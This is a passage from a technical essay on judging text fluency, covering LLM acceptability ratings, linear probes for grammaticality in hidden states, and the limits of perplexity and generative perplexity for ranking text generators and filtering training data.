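The word "acceptable" can lead a model to judge what a sentence claims. In *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026), models rated general statements about categories, like "tigers have stripes", from −3 to +3. Their ratings correlated with people's at 0.79 for GPT-4.1, 0.68 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 0.66 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Whether such a statement sounds right depends on both grammar and facts, such as how many members of the category have the feature. A model that judged a comic novel this way might rate "albino apricots" lower because apricots aren't albino.

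Odd meanings may interfere with judgments even when the question is about form. Some of Johnsen's Norwegian sentences had strange meanings, including one about a man who tries to smash the sky into a thousand pieces. Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 agreed less well with the expected ratings in Norwegian, and Johnsen suggests these meanings may be part of the reason.

*Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* used Claude Opus 4.6 to judge the acceptability of 5,000 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal* and old books, along with 5,000 sentences that the researchers had damaged. Claude accepted 93.72% of the originals and 6.28% of the damaged sentences. At face value, it rejected about one published sentence in 16. However, the two percentages add up to exactly 100, as they would if Claude had picked the better sentence from each pair, so they may be weak evidence of how it judges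 sentences one at a time.

An easy, direct test would be to give a model the Bulwer-Lytton contest sentences together with copies that each contain one grammatical error. A useful judge would accept most of the originals and reject most of the copies.

### Probes of a model's internal states

As a language model reads a sentence, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, which it uses to predict the next token. A probe is a small classifier trained to extract one kind of information from hidden states. If a model represents grammaticality separately from probability, a probe might be able to find that representation.

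*Implicit Representations* trained probes on six open models from the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families, using data that needed no hand labelling. The researchers treated 50,000 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal* and books in Project Gutenberg as grammatical, then made a damaged copy of each by inserting one to five random words, deleting one to five words, or shuffling five neighbouring tokens. For example, "What is his usual food, Nelly?" became "What his , Nelly?"

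The probe reads the hidden state at the last token of the sentence, usually a full stop, because by then the model has processed everything before it. It multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w · h + b

Here h is the hidden state, w contains the weights and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b so that the original sentences get high scores and the damaged copies get low ones. The language model doesn't change. The researchers used a fifth of the sentences to choose which layer of the model to read, and the middle layers usually worked best.

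They then tested the probes on sentences from other sources. The table shows the AUCs for Gemma-2-9B, the larger of the two Gemma models. The CoLA and SyntaxGym figures are approximate.

| Test sentences | Mean log probability | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| BLiMP (English) | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| CoLA (English) | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| SyntaxGym (English) | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| Swedish | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Dutch | 0.63 | 0.73 |
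| Italian | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Russian | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Japanese | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Chinese | 0.58 | 0.67 |

The probe did better than log probability, and so better than perplexity, on all nine collections, although its training sentences were all in English. With the smallest Llama model, it still had a clear advantage in English but little or none in most of the other languages, where its AUC was at most 0.06 higher except in Russian. The probes also classified sentences more accurately than the same six models did when asked directly with a few examples in the prompt, but these models had no chat training, which puts prompting at a disadvantage.

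The Swedish result probably overstates how well the probe works, because those sentences come from ScaLA, which creates errors by deleting or swapping words, much like the errors used to train the probe. BLiMP is a harder test because its errors are quite different. On subject-verb agreement, the Gemma-2-9B probe had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.61 for log probability, even though none of the methods used to corrupt the training sentences deliberately changed a verb ending.

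#### Why the probe seems to track grammar

The grammar probes evidently rely largely on something other than log probability. Damaging a sentence also makes it less probable, so they could have learned to estimate probability, but then they would have ranked sentences in nearly the same order as log probability does. The rank correlation between the two scores was between 0.09 and 0.47, depending on the model and the test. Giving the probe the log probability as an extra input didn't consistently improve it, although the hidden states already contain a good deal of that information. A separate probe could recover more than half of the variation in log probability from them.

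The probe might instead have learned to detect anything odd, including nonsense. The researchers checked this with pairs like "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle", which are both grammatical but not equally plausible. The probes were much worse than log probability at picking the more plausible sentence. A general oddness detector should have done well on these pairs, and a poor probe should have done badly on grammar too. The probes did better than log probability on grammar and worse on plausibility, as we would expect from a score that responds mainly to grammar.

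This also helps explain where the probes were less accurate than log probability. In Dutch, they chose the correct sentence from a pair less often with all four models tested, by two to nine percentage points. Pairing already removes much of the interference from meaning and word frequency, so the probe gains less from being less sensitive to it, and its own mistakes matter more. In English, the probes were more accurate on BLiMP's pairs overall but less accurate on reflexives, where log probability was already right at least 98% of the time.

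Li and Kim's detectors, mentioned earlier, are simpler probes, and they support similar conclusions. Li and Kim averaged the hidden states of the grammatical sentences, did the same for the ungrammatical ones, and used the difference between the two averages as the probe's weights. When they fitted this probe to plausible sentences and tested it on nonsensical ones, its accuracy fell by only about one percentage point on average.

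Li and Kim also found some overlap between grammar and other properties. Probes fitted to one grammatical construction worked on another 56% of the time, but on tests of plausibility, truth and similar properties only 11% of the time. Removing what the probes shared with those other properties barely changed how well they detected errors. When Li and Kim instead removed what a probe shared with other grammar probes, its error detection fell to chance.

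Neither kind of probe is accurate enough to grade individual sentences reliably. Li and Kim's probes classified about two thirds of English sentences correctly in their five strongest models. Even with the best result on BLiMP, an AUC of 0.79, a faulty sentence outscores a correct one about a fifth of the time. The probes' scores also don't reflect plausibility, which is a drawback for measuring fluency because readers care whether a sentence makes sense.

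A trained probe takes little compute to use. It needs a model's hidden states, which companies with closed models don't usually provide, but an open model can score text that a closed model wrote. Someone who already computes perplexity with an open model could get a probe's score from the same run, because the model produces the hidden states anyway to predict each token.

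## Perplexity as a score for generated text and for choosing between models

Ratings, classifiers and probes take more work than perplexity, so many researchers still use perplexity to decide which text generator writes best or which model to use. Perplexity is least reliable for comparing generators, because a generator's output can be changed to have lower perplexity without getting any better.

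### Scoring samples from diffusion models

Most language models are autoregressive, meaning they write one token at a time from left to right. A diffusion language model usually starts with a text of only blanks and fills in many of them at each step, which can be faster. Flow-based models are similar but turn random numbers into text.

Diffusion language models are hard to compare by their perplexity on ordinary test text. For an autoregressive model, we can multiply the token probabilities to get the probability of the text. For a diffusion model, researchers can usually calculate only an upper bound on perplexity, and *Generative Frontiers* (Pynadath, Shi and Zhang, 2026) explains that the gap between this bound and the true value differs from model to model.

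Researchers therefore generate texts with each model and measure the perplexity of those texts under a fixed scoring model, usually GPT-2 Large. This is called generative perplexity. *Beyond Masks* (2026), a paper on a new kind of diffusion model, computes it on 1,024 samples and calls it a widely used measure of quality.

Repetition lowers perplexity, as the experiment with Wikipedia texts showed, so researchers usually report the unigram entropy of the samples as well:

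unigram entropy = −Σ p(v) × ln p(v)

Here p(v) is the share of a text's tokens that are the token v, and the sum runs over the different tokens in the text. A text that repeats one token has an entropy of 0, and a text that uses 225 different tokens equally often has an entropy of ln 225, or about 5.4. Pynadath and colleagues measured the entropy of real texts from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages that Reddit users linked to, and found that the middle half had entropies between 5.37 and 5.55.

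### Nonsense with a leading score

Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, tested this practice with four simple programs that have no trained parameters and cannot write a meaningful text except by luck:

- *Top-k* picks tokens at random from the k most common ones, in proportion to their frequency.
- *Mirror-k* does the same for the first half of the text, then copies that half to make the second.
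- *Periodic-k* lists the k most common tokens in order of frequency, then repeats the list until the text is long enough.
- *Phrase bank-m* strings together random five-token phrases from the m most common ones, with results like "in the world 's largest".

The table compares 1,024-token texts from these programs with texts from models trained on OpenWebText. MDLM, Duo and SEDD are diffusion models.

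| Source | Generative perplexity | Unigram entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Real web text | 17.2 | 5.48 |
| Periodic-400 | 21.6 | 5.97 |
| Autoregressive model | 40.2 | 5.61 |
| MDLM | 48.3 | 5.31 |
| Mirror-5000 | 50.6 | 5.14 |
| Phrase bank-5000 | 60.7 | 4.63 |
| Top-64 | 99.9 | 3.78 |
| Duo | 102.1 | 5.45 |
| SEDD | 125.7 | 5.65 |

Periodic-400 beat every trained model on both measures. The entropy check would probably catch Top-64 and the phrase bank, whose entropies are well below that of real text. A stricter check might also reject Periodic-400 because its entropy is too high, but Periodic-225, which uses a shorter list, avoids that problem. Its entropy of 5.41 is normal for a web page, and its perplexity of 5.8 is about a third of that of real text.

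The low scores come from copying, as they did with the repeated Wikipedia texts. If GPT-2 predicted every repetition of the list with certainty, a perplexity of about 2,600 on the first pass would account for Periodic-400's score of 21.6. The same assumptions give 4.6 for a list of 200 tokens, close to the measured 4.7.

Unigram entropy doesn't detect this because it depends only on how often each token occurs in a text, not on the order of the tokens. A list repeated five times has the same entropy as a random shuffle of the same tokens. Entropy is also computed within each sample separately, so it can't show that Periodic-400 produces exactly the same text every time.

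In a revised version from October 2026, Franca and Tong tried to fix the measure by dividing generative perplexity by the exponential of an entropy that measures how much the token at each position varies from sample to sample. This removes Periodic's advantage because its tokens never vary. But Mirror then scores better than any of the trained diffusion models. Its tokens vary at every position, and the adjustment counts the variation in the second half of each sample even though the first half completely determines the second.

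### How randomness changes the ranking

Generative perplexity can also mislead when nobody is trying to exploit it. Pynadath and colleagues show that it combines two quantities:

ln(generative perplexity) = H(q) + KL(q‖p)

H(q) is the per-token entropy of the generator's distribution q over whole texts, and KL(q‖p) measures, also per token, how far q is from the scoring model's distribution p. A generator can therefore improve its score by becoming less varied, without getting closer to p. If its entropy falls by 0.3 nats per token and KL(q‖p) stays the same, its generative perplexity falls by 26%.

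Most generators have a temperature setting, and lowering it makes them choose probable tokens more often. Pynadath and colleagues compared three diffusion models, MDLM, Duo and CANDI, at three combinations of temperatures, and the ranking by generative perplexity changed completely. They describe the entropies as within about 0.3 of each other, but for one combination the gap was as wide as 0.8, so a reader who checked the entropies might have been suspicious of that combination.

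Even a rounding error can have this effect. *Masked Diffusion Models are Secretly Time-Agnostic Masked Models* (2024) found that a common method of sampling tokens was slightly inaccurate, which reduced the variety of the output and made evaluations unfair. According to *Auto-Regressive Masked Diffusion Models* (2026), the errors come from using 32-bit numbers and act like a lower temperature. That paper used 64-bit numbers instead and adjusted the temperature so that its model's entropy was similar to that of the comparison models.

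Pynadath and colleagues recommend testing each generator at many temperatures and plotting perplexity against entropy, so that researchers can compare generators at the same entropy. Duo had the lowest perplexity of the three models when they matched the entropy of real text, but CANDI had the highest entropy when they matched the perplexity of real text.

This is much fairer than comparing single scores, but it assumes that unigram entropy ranks generators in the same order as H(q). The assumption may be reasonable for models trained in similar ways, but it fails for Periodic-400. Its unigram entropy is higher than any trained model's while its H(q) is zero, so a reader of the plot would wrongly conclude that it is closer to GPT-2's distribution than any of them.

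### Comparing collections of text

Another approach is to check whether a collection of generated texts resembles a collection of human ones. An early proposal, *Language Model Evaluation Beyond Perplexity* (Meister and Cotterell, 2021), compared statistics such as text length and the use of very common words. Franca and Tong recommend several newer measures of this kind, which they call distributional metrics.

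MAUVE, the best known of these measures, uses GPT-2 Large to turn each text into a list of numbers, groups similar texts into clusters, and compares what share of the human texts and what share of the generated texts fall in each cluster. The score is 1 if the shares are identical. It falls if the generator produces texts unlike any human ones or never produces some of the kinds that people write.

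Energy distance needs no language model. It describes each text by features such as its variety of words and how often it names people or places, then calculates:

energy distance = 2 × (average distance between a human and a generated text) − (average distance between two human texts) − (average distance between two generated texts)

The result is zero if the two collections have the same distribution of features. Periodic scores badly because its texts are far from human ones and the distance between any two of its own texts is zero, so the last term subtracts nothing.

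| Source | MAUVE (higher is better) | Energy distance (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive model | 0.919 | 0.4 |
| SEDD | 0.871 | 0.8 |
| MDLM | 0.784 | 1.2 |
| FMLM, one step | 0.016 | 3.4 |
| Phrase bank-5000 | 0.012 | 8.7 |
| Mirror-5000 | 0.006 | 11.2 |
| Periodic-400 | 0.004 | 28.6 |

Both measures rank SEDD above MDLM, although SEDD's generative perplexity is 2.6 times as high. Franca and Tong thought samples from the two models read about equally well, with reasonable grammar but no coherent message.

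FMLM is a flow-based model that can write a whole text in one step. On a collection of news sentences, its generative perplexity was only 14% higher than that of a related model that took 1,024 steps, but its MAUVE score was 0.010 compared with 0.471. Energy distance cleanly separates trained models from the naive programs, as Franca and Tong say distributional metrics do, but MAUVE barely separates one-step FMLM from the phrase bank.

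These metrics also require a large collection of human texts and can't grade a single text. MAUVE scores depend on the number of samples. Every trained generator scored higher with 128 samples than with 1,024, and Duo fell from fourth place to eighth as the number increased. The model used to turn texts into numbers can also change the ranking, and it mattered more than the distance formula.

A more basic limitation is that a collection of generated texts can resemble human text overall without the individual texts being fluent. For the revised paper, nine people made 300 comparisons of 35-word excerpts drawn from 12 trained generators and real web text. They ranked SEDD last, although it had the highest MAUVE score of any diffusion or flow-based model in the earlier benchmark. They ranked ELF-M first and real text third. Each source took part in fewer than 50 comparisons, so small differences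 in rank mean little, and short excerpts can't show whether a text stays coherent.

ELF-M did well with the raters but may have lost variety in the process. Franca and Tong fitted one compression program to human text and another to ELF-M's, then measured how many extra bits each needed for the other's text. The program fitted to human text needed only 0.05 extra bits per byte for ELF-M's output, while the one fitted to ELF-M's output needed 0.18 for human text. This suggests that ELF-M's writing resembles human writing but covers only part of its range. But the programs used only two or three characters of context, so they could detect only very local patterns.

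Generative perplexity was a better measure of fluency among generators that were not exploiting it. Franca and Tong used Nemotron, a large model from NVIDIA, to choose the better-written text from many pairs. Across the 12 trained generators, the rank correlation between perplexity and Nemotron's choices was 0.90. Adding the four naive programs lowered it to 0.46. Nemotron is itself a language model and may favour predictable text as GPT-2 does, but the result suggests that perplexity can be informative as long as no one is optimising for it.

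### The most probable text is rarely the best

A generator that minimized generative perplexity would always produce the scoring model's most probable text. Experiments with human raters suggest that this text would be poor.

Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, had crowdworkers rate 100 continuations of short prompts on a five-point scale. They chose the continuations to cover a wide range of probabilities under a language model. Ratings generally rose with log probability up to about −58 and then fell, a pattern they call the likelihood trap.

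One of their prompts is about a company that changed its phone menu. The perplexities below assume that each continuation has 30 tokens, the length they used in their main experiment.

| Continuation | Log probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly invented names and random letters | −229 | about 2,100 |
| A sensible complaint about the company | −86 | 18 |
| Mostly a copy of the prompt | −23 | 2.2 |

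On the same assumption, the ratings peaked at a perplexity of about 7. This figure applies only to that model and those prompts, so it isn't a useful target for other texts.

Fewer than 0.5% of the texts that the model wrote by ordinary random sampling were probable enough to pass the turning point. The trap matters much more when a program searches for the most probable text or a researcher selects the texts with the lowest perplexity. Zhang and colleagues also tried a method that strongly favoured probable texts but rejected any above the turning point. It still did worse than ordinary methods that choose one token at a time, so avoiding the trap did not make probability a good target.

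Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022), in *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, offer an explanation based on people's use of language to convey information. A very predictable text conveys little, while a very unpredictable one is hard to follow. They therefore expect good text to have a total surprisal close to the model's entropy, which is the average for texts that the model generates at random for the same prompt.

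They tested this on stories that a version of GPT-2 generated in several ways, and on human stories for the same prompts. Five people rated the fluency and naturalness of each story. The surprisal of the human stories and the best-rated generated ones clustered around the entropy, while the worst-rated stories tended to have much lower surprisal. Stories with surprisal within one standard deviation of the entropy had significantly higher ratings on average than the others. The pattern was similar when the researchers divided surprisal by length, so length doesn't explain it.

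Many of the worst-rated stories may have been repetitive, since some of the generation methods are designed to find probable text. The study therefore doesn't establish that people dislike predictability itself. A surprisal close to the entropy doesn't guarantee good writing either. By the earlier estimate, a Periodic list of about 370 tokens would have the same perplexity as real web text.

*MAP's not dead yet* (2023) argues that a fairly small number of bad texts cause most of the problems. For many inputs, the two models it examined assigned the highest probability to an empty text, but the most probable output of a given length was almost always good. High probability may therefore be harmless once a program has excluded faults such as empty or repetitive output, although excluding one fault can expose another.

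Further training on people's preferences can change the relationship between probability and quality again. *A Probability–Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* (2024) gives a formal argument that there is a trade-off between the two in such models, and finds it in experiments with open models. "Quality" here usually means the score from a reward model, a program that predicts which answers people will prefer, so it covers much more than fluency.

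### Confident mistakes and the choice of model

Choosing a model by its perplexity on test data has problems of its own. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, prove that under certain conditions, a model that handles one long input confidently must fail on another with almost no effect on perplexity. The task is to copy a string of 0s and 1s. The proof assumes that:

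- the model is a decoder-only transformer, the usual design for language models, and represents the positions of tokens in a way that meets a technical condition called compactness, as most current methods do
- it always outputs the token it considers most probable
- there is an infinite string whose opening stretches it can copy correctly at any length, giving each correct bit a probability of at least 1 − γ, where γ is less than one half.

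Then for every sufficiently large N, there is another string of length N that the model copies incorrectly, even though the string's average surprisal is below −ln(1 − γ) + ε. Here ε can be any positive number, but a smaller ε may require a longer string. If the model is completely certain about the first string, γ is 0, and the average surprisal on the failed strings approaches zero as they get longer.

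To find the second string, we change one bit of the first. In a long input, changing one bit hardly affects this kind of transformer's predictions, so it outputs the original string and gets the changed bit wrong. Suppose the string has 1,000 bits, and the model gives each of the 999 unchanged bits a probability of 0.999 and the changed bit 0.001. The total surprisal is about 7.9, so the perplexity is 1.008. A perfect copy would have had a perplexity of 1.001.

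Veličković and colleagues checked this with a small transformer and with Google's Gemma 3 4B, using a string of 0s and the same string with a 1 at the end. As the strings got longer, the models became very unlikely to copy the final 1, while the perplexities of the two strings moved closer together. Gemma's results were noisier, partly because it sometimes predicted an early end to its answer.

The theorem is about copying, not directly about grammar, and it proves only that such failures exist. They might never occur in a real test set. The theorem is relevant to fluency because the averaging that hides one wrong bit also hides one wrong verb ending in a long document. A model could make a serious mistake on a few important words and still have excellent perplexity if it predicts everything else well.

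Averaging is not the only problem. Perplexity depends on a model's confidence as well as its accuracy, so the more accurate of two models can have the worse score. For a yes-or-no task on which a model always has the same confidence c and gets a share a of the answers right:

average surprisal = −a × ln(c) − (1 − a) × ln(1 − c)

A model that is right 80% of the time with a confidence of 0.8 has a perplexity of 1.65. One that is right 85% of the time with a confidence of 0.99 has a perplexity of 2.01, because perplexity heavily penalizes confident mistakes. The second model would need an accuracy of about 89% to match the first. This penalty is fair if we want probabilities we can trust, but unhelpful if we only want the most correct answers.

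Veličković and colleagues trained a transformer to tell whether a string contains an odd number of 1s, and saved a copy every 100 training steps. On strings as short as those in training, the correlation between log perplexity and accuracy was −0.94, so lower perplexity was a very good sign of higher accuracy. On strings of 128 bits, eight times the longest in training, the correlation was positive, and the most accurate copy had one of the highest perplexities.

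### Filtering training data

Developers can also use perplexity to filter training documents, discarding those above a cutoff. The earlier results suggest that such a filter would remove a good deal of valid writing. In Momen and colleagues' study, fiction and conversation had considerably higher perplexity than academic writing, so a cutoff that removed only obvious garbage from academic papers could remove many ordinary sentences from novels. The filter could also discard very short texts and dialect, but it would probably keep a page that repeats the same advertisement 20 times.

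Guo, Shang and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity*, likewise warn that grammatical and coherent text can have high perplexity if its language is unusual or creative. They trained a series of models, each on the previous one's output, and found that the writing became less varied, especially in creative tasks. They used perplexity only to check that the models' scores stayed within a reasonable range, and did not treat a lower score as better.

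A loose cutoff may still be useful. *Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model* (2025) tested how well a cutoff on log probability separated correct from incorrect answers to mathematical and common-sense questions. Raising a very low cutoff helped at first, because extremely improbable answers were usually wrong, but raising it further made little difference and eventually made the results worse. The paper concludes that probability is better for rejecting bad answers than for choosing the best one. The test measured correctness rather than fluency, but removing only the most extreme documents would also keep more of the unusual ones.

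### Comparing models on the same text

Perplexity is cheap and simple to calculate. Scoring a text takes one pass through an existing model, and requires no human raters and no reference text. For comparing models on the same held-out text, which means text that none of them trained on, it also has a sound mathematical basis:

ln(perplexity on held-out text) ≈ H(r) + KL(r‖q)

Here r is the distribution of real text and q is the model's distribution. H(r) is the same for every model, so the model with the lowest perplexity has the distribution closest to that of real text by this measure. Generative perplexity lacks this property because its entropy term is the entropy of the generator, which varies between generators.

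The order of r and q also matters. KL(r‖q) is large when a model gives low probability to text that people write, so a model can't improve its score by putting most of its probability on a few safe phrases. The Periodic program would have infinite perplexity on any ordinary text because it gives zero probability to everything outside its list.

To compare models by perplexity, researchers must use models with the same tokenizer or correct for the difference. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* compared 19 models on the same Wikipedia text and found that tokenizer differences changed perplexity by up to 21.6%. For diffusion models, comparing upper bounds on perplexity can still rank the models wrongly. The held-out text should also resemble the text the model will process, since perplexity stopped tracking accuracy in the experiment with 128-bit strings.

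Even then, a model can predict text well without writing it well. Pynadath and colleagues consider held-out perplexity a useful guide to how well a large model will perform after further training. For small models that will receive no further training, they think it makes more sense to evaluate the generated text.
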